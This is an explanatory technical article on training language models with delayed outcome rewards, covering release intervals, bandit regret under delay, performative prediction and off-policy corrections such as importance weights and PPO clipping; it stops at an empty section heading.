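# Training AI on Outcomes That Take Longer to Resolve Than the Next Model Takes to Ship

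## Outcome delays and release intervals

Outcome-based training rewards an AI model for the result of an answer or action, not for the steps that led to it. Developers of large language models use it mainly for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check a result within seconds. Many results that people care about take far longer. It takes quarters to find out whether a business plan works, and years to find out whether a new drug does. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each released a new leading model every one to two months. By the time a result that takes half a year comes in, the developer has therefore already replaced the model several times.

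### How the training works

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Outcome-based training comes afterwards, usually as reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. For example, the training software might give the model a faulty program and have it write eight separate repairs. A second program runs each repair against a set of unit tests (short checks that code does what it should) and gives a reward of 1 if the repair passes and 0 if it fails. If three pass, the software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make those three repairs more probable and the other five less so. The adjusted model then goes on to the next task.

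Researchers call the model, seen as a rule for choosing actions, a policy. They write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to task x. In the simplest version of the method, one answer changes the weights θ by

Δθ = α · (R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here R is the reward for that answer, b is the average reward over all eight attempts, and α is a small step size. The last term is the direction to move the weights to make y more probable. R − b is 0.625 for a passing repair, which moves the weights in that direction, and −0.375 for a failing one, which moves them in the opposite direction. Everything in the formula except the rewards is available as soon as the model answers, so if R takes ninety days to arrive, the weight update has to wait ninety days.

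A verifiable reward is one that an automatic check computes, such as a unit test's 1 or 0 or a match with the known answer to a mathematics problem. A patient's five-year survival is objective but not verifiable in this sense, because no program can compute it today. When an outcome is slow or expensive to measure, developers often reward a proxy, which is a quantity they can measure early. A programmer's acceptance of a suggested edit is a proxy for whether the edit still works a year later. Even a passed test is a proxy for sound software, because tests cover only some of the conditions the software will run under.

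The formula also holds only for on-policy data, meaning answers from the model now in training. Answers from another model, or from an earlier version of the same one, are off-policy, and without a correction, a training step based on them may no longer raise the current model's average reward. Delay turns on-policy data into off-policy data. If a model makes a forecast in March and its developer keeps training it, then by the time the result arrives in June, the forecast is from an earlier version of the model.

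### Five durations

People often conflate five durations when they discuss slow or "long-horizon" tasks. Suppose a company asks a model to set the price of a new product and will judge the choice by the next quarter's profit. The task length is the time the work takes, which might be a day for a skilled analyst. The outcome delay is the time from the decision to the profit figure, about ninety days. The time between weight updates is a few minutes or hours if the developer has a training run under way. The release interval is the time between one major model and the next, and the developer ships its next one some weeks later. The fifth duration is the time over which the link between actions and results shifts. For example, a rival may bring out a similar product during the quarter, so that last month's best price is now too high. Statisticians call such a changing world nonstationary.

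The length of a task does not determine how long its outcome takes to resolve. An economist can forecast next year's inflation in twenty minutes but must wait more than a year for the figure. A mathematician can spend a month on a formal proof that a proof-checking program accepts or rejects in under a minute. Longer tasks do delay feedback on their early steps. In a week-long software project, the final tests can't score a design decision from the first morning until the project is done. But task length is usually measured in human time, and a model may finish the same project in an afternoon. So the growing length of the tasks that models can handle does not by itself mean that training them involves longer waits for results.

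The release interval is also a poor guide to how often a developer updates a product and how long a model takes to make. A developer may update a product that is already in use, as the company behind the code editor Cursor does several times a day. Work on successive models also overlaps. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the developers' own announcements and model pages, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with a knowledge cutoff (the end date of its pretraining text) of June 2026 and a release date of 9 November. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in the more than four months between those dates.

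How fast the world changes depends on the subject and is unrelated to when models are released. A drug that lowers a fever today will still do so in ten years. An advertisement can lose its effect in a season, and a new version of a software library can make a correct answer wrong overnight.

### Typical outcome delays

The delays below are round figures for comparison, not measurements.

| Outcome | Typical outcome delay | What sets the delay |
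|---|---|---|
| Unit test on a code repair | Seconds | Running the program |
| User's reaction to a code edit | Within an hour | The user reading, keeping or undoing the edit |
| News forecasting question | Days to weeks | The date of the event |
| Result of a business quarter | 90 days | The accounting period |
| Drug trial | Years | Recruiting patients and following their health |

Faster computers shorten only the first of these waits. A developer with more users or more forecasting questions gets more results per day, but each result still takes just as long to arrive.

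### How often developers release

In a *Fast Company* article that *Asharq Al-Awsat* republished in Arabic, Mark Sullivan (2026) counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI released in 2026 up to 22 September. Anthropic released one every 46 days in the first half of the year and one every 26 days in the second. OpenAI slowed slightly, from one every 46 days to one every 51.

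Individual release dates support the last of those figures. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and GPT-5.6 on 9 July, the latter after the US administration asked it to delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September, and the cheaper models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. The gaps between these releases are 77, 56 and 19 days, an average of 51.

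Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, 48 days after Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, 56 days after GPT-6 Sol and Luna. FORSMILE's weekly Japanese news list, *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), includes no newer flagship from either company for the week to 6 December. With these gaps included, the second-half average is 52 days for OpenAI and about 31 for Anthropic. Anthropic's releases had slowed somewhat by November after a faster pace in the summer.

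The reliability of such averages depends on which models are counted as major. OpenAI's 52-day average excludes GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, which the company released in the autumn. That exclusion is hard to defend because the count includes GPT-6 Sol, and adding both models lowers the average to 35 days. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), also counted smaller and cheaper models and found 14 releases from OpenAI and 12 from Anthropic by 18 November, or one every 23 days for OpenAI and every 27 for Anthropic. Segreto's *The Release Clock* (2026), an individual's newsletter, covers a longer period, from March 2023 to mid-July 2026. It includes only flagship text and reasoning models throughout, and counts models from the same family released on the same day as one.

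| Count | Period | Anthropic (days) | OpenAI (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto | 2024 | 116 | 103 |
| Segreto | 2025 | 55 | 52 |
| Segreto | 2026 to mid-July | 29 | 35 |
| Sullivan | First half of 2026 | 46 | 46 |
| Sullivan | July to 22 September 2026 | 26 | 51 |
| The same count, extended | July to mid-November 2026 | about 31 | 52 |
| Amar Ujala, all sizes | 2026 to 18 November | 27 | 23 |

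For roughly the first half of 2026, Sullivan puts Anthropic's release interval at 46 days, over 50% longer than Segreto's figure of 29. Both still put the interval at one to two months.

Much shorter published intervals come from pooling companies' releases. In *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) ("a new flagship every six days on average"), the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan combined the same fourteen OpenAI and Anthropic models to get one release every 19 days, then added at least 28 models from ten Chinese developers to get one every six days. Segreto points out that the combined rate rises whenever another company is included, even if no company works any faster. For training, the relevant interval is the one between a single developer's models, because that developer's next model is the one that might learn from the result.

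Many of these "flagship" releases are also smaller than the word suggests. Sullivan notes that the time between wholly new flagships changed little at either company during 2026, and that many releases, such as those of 22 September, repackage and often reprice an existing leading model. Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* likewise describes Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as follow-ups that perform similarly to their predecessors at a lower price. The programmer and writer Simon Willison, in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), says new models are usually incremental improvements, though a small improvement occasionally makes something usable that had not worked before. Segreto suspects that part of the speed-up since 2024 came from companies no longer saving their improvements for one big annual launch, a change they can make only once.

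Model improvement has sped up along with the release schedule. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. Customers also treat the minor releases as replacements. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026) cites data from the software company Vercel that put a model's half-life in use at about six weeks.

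The release interval may soon lengthen at Anthropic. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, and he called the six-week delay substantial. A CNN report, which Scripps News ran as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, goes further than the Associated Press, stating that Anthropic is pausing the general release of new advanced models.

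### The delay-to-release ratio

Dividing the outcome delay by the release interval gives a rough estimate of how many releases will ship before the outcome is known. The table uses the second-half release intervals of 31 and 52 days, with assumed outcome delays of two weeks for a news question and three years for a drug trial.

| Outcome | Outcome delay | Ratio at 31 days (Anthropic) | Ratio at 52 days (OpenAI) |
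|---|---|---|---|
| News forecasting question | 14 days | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Result of a business quarter | 90 days | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Drug trial | 1,095 days | 35 | 21 |

When the ratio of outcome delay to release interval is below 1, the result may arrive while the model that made the forecast is still the newest. If releases are evenly spaced and the forecast falls at a random moment between two of them, the chance of this is 1 minus the ratio, or 55 per cent at Anthropic's pace and 73 per cent at OpenAI's. A unit test that takes ten seconds has a ratio of about four millionths at Anthropic's shorter interval. Above 1, the chance is zero. By the time a quarter's accounts are in, Anthropic will have shipped two or three successors and OpenAI one or two.

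By Segreto's count, the ratio of a business quarter to the release interval in 2024 was 0.8 for Anthropic and 0.9 for OpenAI, so a quarterly result could arrive before the next model shipped. Segreto's ratios for the first half of 2026 were 3.1 and 2.6, because both companies were releasing models more often.

The quarter is also the row that depends most on the choice of interval. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two models from its top tier, 75 days apart. With that interval, the quarter's ratio is only 1.2, and it falls below 1 again if wholly new flagships come more than 90 days apart. The drug trial's ratio is still about 15 with the 75-day interval.

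## What delay costs a learner in a stable world and in a changing one

A developer can still learn from slow results when the ratio is above 1, because it can wait for many of them at once. Suppose a company uses a model to decide how to welcome new customers, and counts a success when a customer is still subscribed 90 days later. If 1,000 customers join every day, then after the first 90 days the company gets 1,000 results a day, as many as it would get with no delay, and about 90,000 are outstanding at any time. By the end of the first year it has about 275,000 results from 365,000 customers, and the other 90,000 come in over the next quarter.

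Delay limits how often the company can act on what it has learned. Each correction takes a full cycle, in which the company changes the model's behaviour, waits for the results, and uses them to decide on the next change. A year has 8,760 hours, so a five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 successive corrections a year. A 90-day cycle allows four, and a one-year cycle allows one. Having more customers makes each correction better informed, but it doesn't increase the number of successive corrections the company can make in a year.

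### Bandit problems and regret

Theorists study this limit with bandit problems, which take their name from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A learner has K possible actions, each with an average reward that it does not know. In each of T rounds it picks one action and sees the reward for that action only, so it has to divide its rounds between trying actions out and using the best one it has found. Regret is the reward it gives up by not choosing the best action every time:

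R = T · μ* − Σ μ(aₜ)

Here μ* is the average reward of the best action, and μ(aₜ) is the average reward of the action chosen in round t. If a phone call keeps 55 per cent of new customers and a series of emails keeps 50 per cent, each customer who gets the emails adds 0.05 to the regret. Emailing all 365,000 customers in a year would mean 18,250 fewer subscriptions than calling them. If a learner is improving, its regret grows more slowly than T, and its average regret per round shrinks toward zero. If its regret keeps growing in proportion to T, the learner is still making the same mistakes.

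A bandit problem is much simpler than training a language model, which has to produce long answers to many kinds of requests. But the bandit problem isolates the effect of delay, and its results have proofs.

### Few corrections can be enough in a stable world

Medicine has long worked with few corrections. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, point out that all clinical trials run in batches, because doctors can't wait for each patient's outcome before treating the next. They analysed a simple policy for two treatments. In each batch, half the patients get each treatment, and a statistical test then checks whether one is clearly better. If so, all later patients get the better treatment. If the test is still undecided before the last batch, everyone in that batch gets the treatment with the higher average outcome so far, since no later patients would benefit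 from more testing.

*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the analysis to any number of actions. With K actions, T rounds and M batches, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order √K · T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))), apart from logarithmic factors. The table shows this for a million rounds, without the factor √K.

| Batches | Corrections | Power of T | Order of regret at T = 1,000,000 |
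|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 3 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 1/2 | 1,000 |

Three corrections bring the regret to within a factor of 1.6 of what a learner achieves by correcting itself after every round. Adjusting the batch sizes in response to results brings essentially no further gain. If one action is clearly better than the rest, the ideal regret is much lower and takes more batches to reach. Even then, according to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), a number of batches proportional to log T is enough, and adding more improves the regret by at most a constant factor.

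A language model should also act differently in different cases, which a plain bandit problem doesn't capture. In *Batched Nonparametric Contextual Bandits*, Jiang and Ma (2024) studied problems where the best action varies smoothly with the features of each case. They again found that a learner needs only a nearly constant number of updates to match the regret of continuous learning, up to logarithmic factors.

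These results depend on starting small. In the four-batch plan for a million rounds, the first batch has about 1,600 rounds and the last has about 600,000. A drug company can work like this by running a small pilot before a large trial, but the company in the example can't if it has to welcome 1,000 customers a day from the start, because it will have made 90,000 choices before its first results come in.

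### Why delay adds in one case and multiplies in another

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, analyzed how delay affects regret in such a continuous stream of decisions. They found that delay adds to regret in stochastic problems, where the rewards for each action come from one fixed distribution. It multiplies regret in adversarial problems, where the rewards may change from round to round in any way, as if an opponent had picked them. Regret there is measured against the best single action in hindsight.

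Their method for stochastic problems keeps a queue of results for each action and feeds them to an ordinary learning algorithm designed for instant feedback. When the algorithm selects an action, it gets a stored result for that action if there is one. If the queue is empty, the learner actually takes the action, and repeats it until a result comes in. The order of the results doesn't matter in a stable world, where a phone call in January is as informative as one in March. The extra regret from each action is therefore at most the number of its outstanding results multiplied by how much worse it is than the best action.

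Joulani and colleagues also adapted a standard algorithm, UCB1, which always picks the action with the highest plausible reward. For two actions that differ by Δ, their bound on its regret is

R ≤ 8 ln T / Δ + 3.5 Δ + Δ · G

where G is the largest number of results outstanding at once for the worse action. For the company's first year, with Δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2,050 lost subscriptions without delay. The 90-day wait adds up to 0.05 × 90,000 = 4,500, for a total of about 6,550. After two years the bound is only about 6,660, because the cost of the delay does not recur.

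Old results are less useful in an adversarial problem, because each one describes only its own round. For a delay of d rounds, Joulani and colleagues run d + 1 copies of a learning algorithm in turn, so that each copy has its last result before it acts again. Each copy learns from only one in every d + 1 rounds. If regret without delay grows as √T over T rounds, the copies' combined regret grows as (d + 1) · √(T/(d + 1)), which equals √(d + 1) · √T. A delay of 1,000 rounds therefore multiplies regret by about 32.

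That factor turned out to be larger than necessary. Joulani and colleagues had acknowledged that they had no proof the multiplication was unavoidable for bandit problems. *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues, 2016) used a single learner that updates whenever a result arrives, and proved that the best possible regret is of order √((K + d)T), again up to logarithmic factors. With 10 actions and a delay of 1,000 rounds, delay multiplies regret by about 10. The proof relies on limiting how far the learner's choice probabilities can move within d rounds. A longer delay therefore requires smaller steps, because the results that would show whether recent steps were right haven't arrived yet.

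Because √((K + d)T) is never more than √(KT) + √(dT), theorists now often describe delay as adding to regret in both stochastic and adversarial problems. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) states that in stochastic problems the added regret depends on the number of missing results and does not grow with the number of rounds, while in adversarial problems it does.

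Similar results hold when each decision is a sequence of steps, as in the work of an AI agent. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) studies a learner that sees the losses from each episode late. If it eventually sees the losses for all the actions it could have taken, its regret grows at most as the square root of the number of episodes plus the total delay, with both terms under the root. If it sees only the losses for its own actions, and those losses are adversarial, the guarantee weakens to the same sum raised to the power of two-thirds. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026) adapts methods for instant feedback to delayed feedback.

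### When the world changes before the results arrive

The adversarial results allow for change, but they compare the learner only with the best single action, which is a low standard. If phone calls work best for half the year and emails for the other half, the best single action may be mediocre all year, and a learner can match it while missing the switch. *Non-Stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025) and other work on changing environments therefore use dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best action at each moment.

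Delay does much more harm by this measure. Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, consider a world that changes abruptly every d rounds, where d is also the delay. Each result is obsolete when it arrives. There are T/d changes, and each adds about d rounds of regret, so the total is about T and the learner learns nothing useful. In the running example, if the better method switched between calls and emails every 90 days, the results arriving each quarter would describe the previous one, and a company that acted on them would choose the wrong method every time.

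More generally, Vernade and colleagues show that if the world changes Γ times, a learner that sees only the delayed results has a worst-case regret of at least order √(K(Γ + 1)T) + (Γ + 1)d, up to a maximum of T. The delay d is added once in a stable world, where Γ is zero, and once more for every change.

#### A stable link from early signals to results

Their way out is an early signal. After each action the learner immediately sees one of S possible signals, and the reward follows d rounds later. The expected reward of action a at time t is

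ρₜ(a) = Σ pₜ(s | a) · r(s)

where pₜ(s | a) is the chance that the action leads to signal s, and r(s) is the average reward after that signal. The chances pₜ may change at any time, but the rewards r(s) must stay fixed. The model also assumes that once the signal is known, the action makes no further difference to the reward. Vernade and colleagues give the example of recommending books. A book's popularity comes and goes, and with it the chance that a user downloads it, but someone who has downloaded it may be as likely as ever to read it.

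For the company, the signal could be whether a customer finishes setting up an account on the first day. Suppose 70 per cent of customers who finish are still subscribed after 90 days, against 30 per cent of those who don't. If calls get 62.5 per cent of customers to finish, retention is 0.625 × 70 + 0.375 × 30 = 55 per cent. If the share who finish then drops to 40 per cent, retention falls to 46 per cent. The company can see the drop in completed setups within days and switch to emails long before the affected customers reach day 90.

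The algorithm, NSD-UCRL2, estimates the chances pₜ from only the most recent W rounds and the rewards r(s) from every result received so far. It then allows for uncertainty in both and picks the action with the highest plausible value. A long window W leaves the estimates of pₜ wrong for longer after a change, and a short one makes them noisy. The window that gives the best guarantee depends on the number of changes, which the learner would have to know roughly in advance.

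With that window, regret is at most of order T^(2/3) · (ΓKS)^(1/3) + √(ST) + S(d + 1), ignoring logarithmic factors. The delay appears only in the last term, and Γ does not multiply it. Without the signals, the delay adds regret after every change, so the signals reduce regret the most when there are more changes than kinds of signal. Very many kinds of signal can cancel the benefit, because the learner has to estimate a reward for each one.

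Vernade and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation, with four actions, three signals and 8,000 rounds. The best action changed after rounds 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000, and the delay was 100, 500 or 1,000 rounds. NSD-UCRL2 and a Bayesian variant had lower regret than every competitor except those given extra information, such as the times of the changes. For two standard algorithms that ignored the signals, regret grew in proportion to time. At long delays, the same was true of a version that ignored the signals but restarted exactly when the best action changed, so knowing when a change has happened helps little if the learner must still wait for outcomes to find out which action is now best.

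The simulation had the stable link built in, so it can't show how common such links are. The researchers also tested an imperfect link by making the signal random in a share of rounds and letting the reward in those rounds depend directly on the action. In a stable world without delay, the algorithm did about as well as an ordinary one when this share was 10 per cent. At 30 per cent, it failed if the direct effect changed which action was best. In a changing world with a 500-round delay, it still learned at small shares and clearly beat the ordinary algorithms, but at 50 per cent none of the algorithms solved the problem. An early signal can be useful without being perfect, as long as it still points to the right action, and the same condition applies to developers who reward early signals in practice.

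#### How much an early signal saves

*Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) examines which link in the chain from action to signal to result has to be stable. It lets each link be either stochastic or adversarial and finds that this choice affects the order of the regret only for the link from signal to result. The paper measures regret against the best fixed action, not dynamic regret.

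| Link from signal to result | Order of regret |
|---|---|
| Adversarial | √((K + d)T) |
| Stochastic | √((K + min(S, d))T) |

When the link between signals and outcomes is adversarial, the regret rate is the same as the one Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found without signals. If finishing the setup predicts loyalty in one month and cancellation in the next, then in the worst case it doesn't help the learner, even if phone calls reliably get customers to finish. If the link is stochastic, the rate depends on the number of signals instead of the delay whenever that number is smaller. With K = 10 actions, a delay of d = 1,000 rounds and S = 20 signals, the rate is √(1,010 T) for an adversarial link and √(30 T) for a stochastic one, which is lower by a factor of about 5.8.

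Once the learner has at least d results for a signal, the algorithm (MetaBIO) stops waiting for new ones and uses an estimate of that signal's average loss instead. This limits the total delay to 2Sd² rounds, compared with dT for an ordinary learner. With the numbers above, the total delay over a million rounds is at most 40 million rounds instead of a billion.

The factor of 5.8 holds only in the long run. Esposito and colleagues also prove that a loss of order d√S is unavoidable, because the learner must wait at first to find out what each signal means. This loss is small only when T is well above d², which is a million rounds in this example. The advantage of MetaBIO also shrank in simulations with a delay of 100 rounds as the number of signals rose from 4 to 12. With 14 signals and a delay of 4 rounds, it did worse than an algorithm that ignored the signals. A second version, MetaAdaBIO,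 avoids this problem by ignoring the signals until the accumulated delay is large enough to make them worthwhile.

Theory is less settled for a learner that has no useful signals and must track a changing world from delayed results alone. Vernade and colleagues thought it would be straightforward to show that recent change-detecting algorithms come close to their lower bound despite delay. Three years later, Esposito and colleagues wrote that no algorithm yet had a guarantee for delayed feedback in a world that switches. *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (2026) treats delayed feedback together with a moving benchmark.

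### Gradual drift

Most markets change gradually. Suppose instead that the advantage of calls over emails follows a random walk, moving up or down each week by a random amount, typically 2 percentage points, regardless of earlier moves. Independent moves partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of time, and knowledge that is D weeks old has a typical error of 2√D points. This error reaches 5 points when D = 6.25, so after about six weeks it is as large as a 5-point advantage.

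The table shows what is left of a 5-point advantage that the company measured exactly, but some time ago. It assumes that the moves follow a normal distribution. The last column shows how much retention the company loses on average by sticking with the old favourite instead of choosing with knowledge of today's advantage.

| Age of the knowledge | Typical error (points) | Chance that calls are still better | Average loss (points) |
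|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.3 | Nearly 100% | 0.0 |
| 2 weeks | 2.8 | 96% | 0.0 |
| 6.25 weeks | 5.0 | 84% | 0.4 |
| 90 days | 7.2 | 76% | 1.0 |
| 1 year | 14.4 | 64% | 3.6 |

Gradual drift is therefore less harmful than the abrupt changes in Vernade and colleagues' worst case. A 90-day-old result still favours the better method three times out of four, so acting on it beats guessing. The company mainly loses the chance to switch methods when the advantage reverses.

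Collecting more data hardly helps when the world changes during the delay. If the company compares the two methods on one week's 7,000 customers, the sampling error in the difference is about 1.2 points. Drift over 90 days brings the total error to 7.3 points. Ten times as many customers would lower it only to 7.2. In a stable world, the same increase would cut the error by more than two-thirds.

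The speed of the drift matters more than the length of the delay, because the time the drift takes to swamp an advantage is inversely proportional to the square of its speed. If the weekly move were 0.2 points instead of 2, the 5-point advantage would last 625 weeks, or twelve years, and a one-year delay would do little harm.

These calculations depend on how much the world changed while the company waited, not on how often the developer released new models. New models still complicate learning, because the late results come from an older model's behaviour and because new models can change the world.

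### When the model changes its own outcomes

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example and calls predictions that influence the outcome they predict "performative". *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, argues that this happens whenever a model makes predictions about people, and that it changes the data developers use to train later versions.

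Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average error on a fixed set of data. In performative prediction the data depend on the model in use. Perdomo and colleagues write 𝒟(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from deploying a model with weights θ. Its performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from 𝒟(θ)

where Z is a case with its outcome, ℓ is the error of the model on that case, and E is the average. The weights appear twice, once in the error and once in the distribution, so changing the model to fit the data also changes the data.

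In practice, developers respond by retraining. They collect the outcomes of the deployed model, fit a new model to them and deploy that. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a two-step cycle in which the developer optimises the model and deploying it then shifts the distribution. If the process settles, it ends at what Perdomo and colleagues call a performatively stable model, which is the best fit to the outcomes it causes.

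Their simplest example is a biased coin, which can be restated for loans with made-up numbers. Suppose 70 per cent of a risky group default when the bank forecasts 50 per cent for everyone, and each point of forecast above 50 adds a quarter of a point to the default rate. A model trained on the first data forecasts 70 per cent, so the bank raises its interest rates, and 75 per cent default. The next model forecasts 75 per cent, and 76.25 per cent default. Each retraining closes three-quarters of the remaining gap between the forecast and 76.7 per cent, the level at which the forecast matches the outcome.

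Performative risk can be lower than it is at this match. Suppose there is also a safe group with the mirror-image numbers, and the error is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The risk is then lowest when the model forecasts 90 per cent for the risky group, of whom 80 per cent default. The forecast is off by 10 points, but the average squared error falls from 0.179 to 0.170, because outcomes are easier to predict when more of a group has the same one. Ordinary retraining does not move toward this forecast, because each round treats the data as fixed. Outcome-based training could, because it rewards a forecast for how well it fits what happens after people have reacted to it.

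Repeated retraining doesn't always settle on one model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the event never happens if the model forecasts a chance of at least one-half, and always happens if the forecast is lower. Each retraining then switches the forecast between 0 and 1. A traffic forecast could work this way if drivers avoid a road whenever the model predicts a jam. The researchers prove that retraining settles when ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model, β limits how sharply the slope of the error function can change, and γ is the least amount by which that function curves upward. Large neural networks do not have error functions with such regular curvature, so the theorem gives no guarantee for language models. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same data distribution, which rules out changes that the model didn't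 cause.

Delay is harder to overcome here than in a stable world. The company with 1,000 new customers a day could wait for all their results at the same time, but nobody can observe how borrowers react to a model before a bank has used it. If defaults take a year to show up, the forecast in the loan example needs two years and two retrainings to get from 70 per cent to within half a point of its stable value. Deploying a new model every month, each trained on the latest borrowers whose outcomes are known, would not speed this up. Each model would learn from reactions to the one deployed a year earlier, so the gap would still shrink by only three-quarters a year.

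## When the results belong to an earlier model

In the loan example, each retraining used data from borrowers who had reacted to an older model. Researchers call this mismatch policy staleness. In language-model training, they usually measure it as the number of weight updates between the model that generated an answer and the model being trained on it.

### Why the update needs the model's own answers

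The update rule Δθ = α · (R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) comes from the slope of the model's average reward. That average is Σ π(y | x) · R(y), summed over all possible answers, and its slope is Σ R(y) · ∇π(y | x). Because ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, the slope can also be written as

Σ π(y | x) · R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The slope is the average of R · ∇ log π over answers that the current model writes, so the training software can estimate it by sampling answers from that model. An older model produces the same answers with different frequencies, so the average over its answers is not the slope.

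Suppose the company's old model chose emails for 90 per cent of new customers and calls for the other 10 per cent, while the new model chooses each half the time. As before, calls keep 55 per cent of customers and emails keep 50. A single weight controls the choice, and higher values make calls more likely. For the new model, ∇ log π is then 0.5 for a call and −0.5 for an email. Averaged over the new model's own choices, the update without a baseline is 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.0125, which favours calls. Averaged over the old model's choices, it is 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.50 × 0.5 = −0.1975, which favours emails only because the old model chose them so often.

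Using the old model's average reward as the baseline b restores the right direction here, but a baseline can also cause problems. Subtracting b from every reward pushes down the probability of every stored answer. If the answers are the model's own, these pushes cancel on average, because probabilities must sum to 1. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows that they don't cancel when another model wrote the answers, and instead push the learner away from that model. A small difference between the two models can then grow with each update.

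### Importance weights

The standard correction multiplies each old result by an importance weight:

w = π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

Weighted this way, the average over the old model's answers equals the average over the new model's answers, as *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) sets out. Of the 1,000 customers in the company's log, 900 got emails and 450 of them stayed, while 100 got calls and 55 of them stayed. Each email has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each call has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted number who stayed is 250 + 275 = 525, so the estimate is 52.5 per cent, exactly what the new model would achieve.

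The correction makes the estimate less precise because 100 calls now count as 500, so any luck in their results is also multiplied by five. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is about 360 for these 1,000 customers. If the old model had never called anyone, there would be no calls to weight, and we could not use the log to estimate how well calls work.

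The loss is much worse for long outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and w is the product of the ratios between each token's probability under the new model and under the old one. If the new model is 1 per cent more likely than the old one to choose each of 1,000 tokens, w is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000. If it is 1 per cent less likely, w is about 1/23,000. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) warns that in long agent runs these weights can span several orders of magnitude, so that a few samples dominate the average.

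Differences in opposite directions partly cancel. If each ratio is 1 per cent too high or too low at random, a typical weight over 1,000 tokens is off by a factor of only 1.4. But reasoning models can write 32,000 tokens, and at that length the factor is about 6. A thousand stored answers of that length would have an effective sample size of about 42.

Many training methods therefore weight each token by its own ratio instead of multiplying the ratios together. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a trade-off that accepts bias to avoid the high variance of the full, unbiased product. The bias arises because a token's ratio corrects for what the new model would do at that point, but not for how often it would get there. If an old agent opened the wrong file at step 3 of a 50-step task, the other 47 steps show how to recover from a mistake the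 new agent may not make. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) finds that this error grows with the drift between the two models, summed over the whole run.

How a run ends also depends on the old model's abilities. A new model might have succeeded after the same first ten steps where the old one failed. *COPC* (2026) calls this advantage staleness and corrects for it separately.

### Clipping

PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, also limits how far a token's ratio can move before training ignores the token. It maximises the average of

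min(u · A, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where u is the token's ratio, A is the advantage (roughly R − b), and ε is often 0.2. Suppose a token in a successful answer had a probability of 0.10 under the old model. If the new model gives it 0.11, u is 1.1 and training raises its probability further. If the new model already gives it 0.13, u is 1.3, the clipped term stays at 1.2 · A, and the token has no effect on the update. In a failed answer, training ignores a token once its ratio is below 0.8. GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several answers to the same task, clips in the same way.

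Clipping discards tokens on which the two models differ most, which lowers variance but adds some bias. Capping the weights in the customer log has a similar effect. With a cap of 2, the 100 calls count as 200 instead of 500, and the effective sample size doubles to about 720. But calls now have too little influence on the average, so after dividing by the total weight, the estimate is 51.4 per cent instead of 52.5. Collecting data on more customers does not remove that error.

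### How stale the data can be

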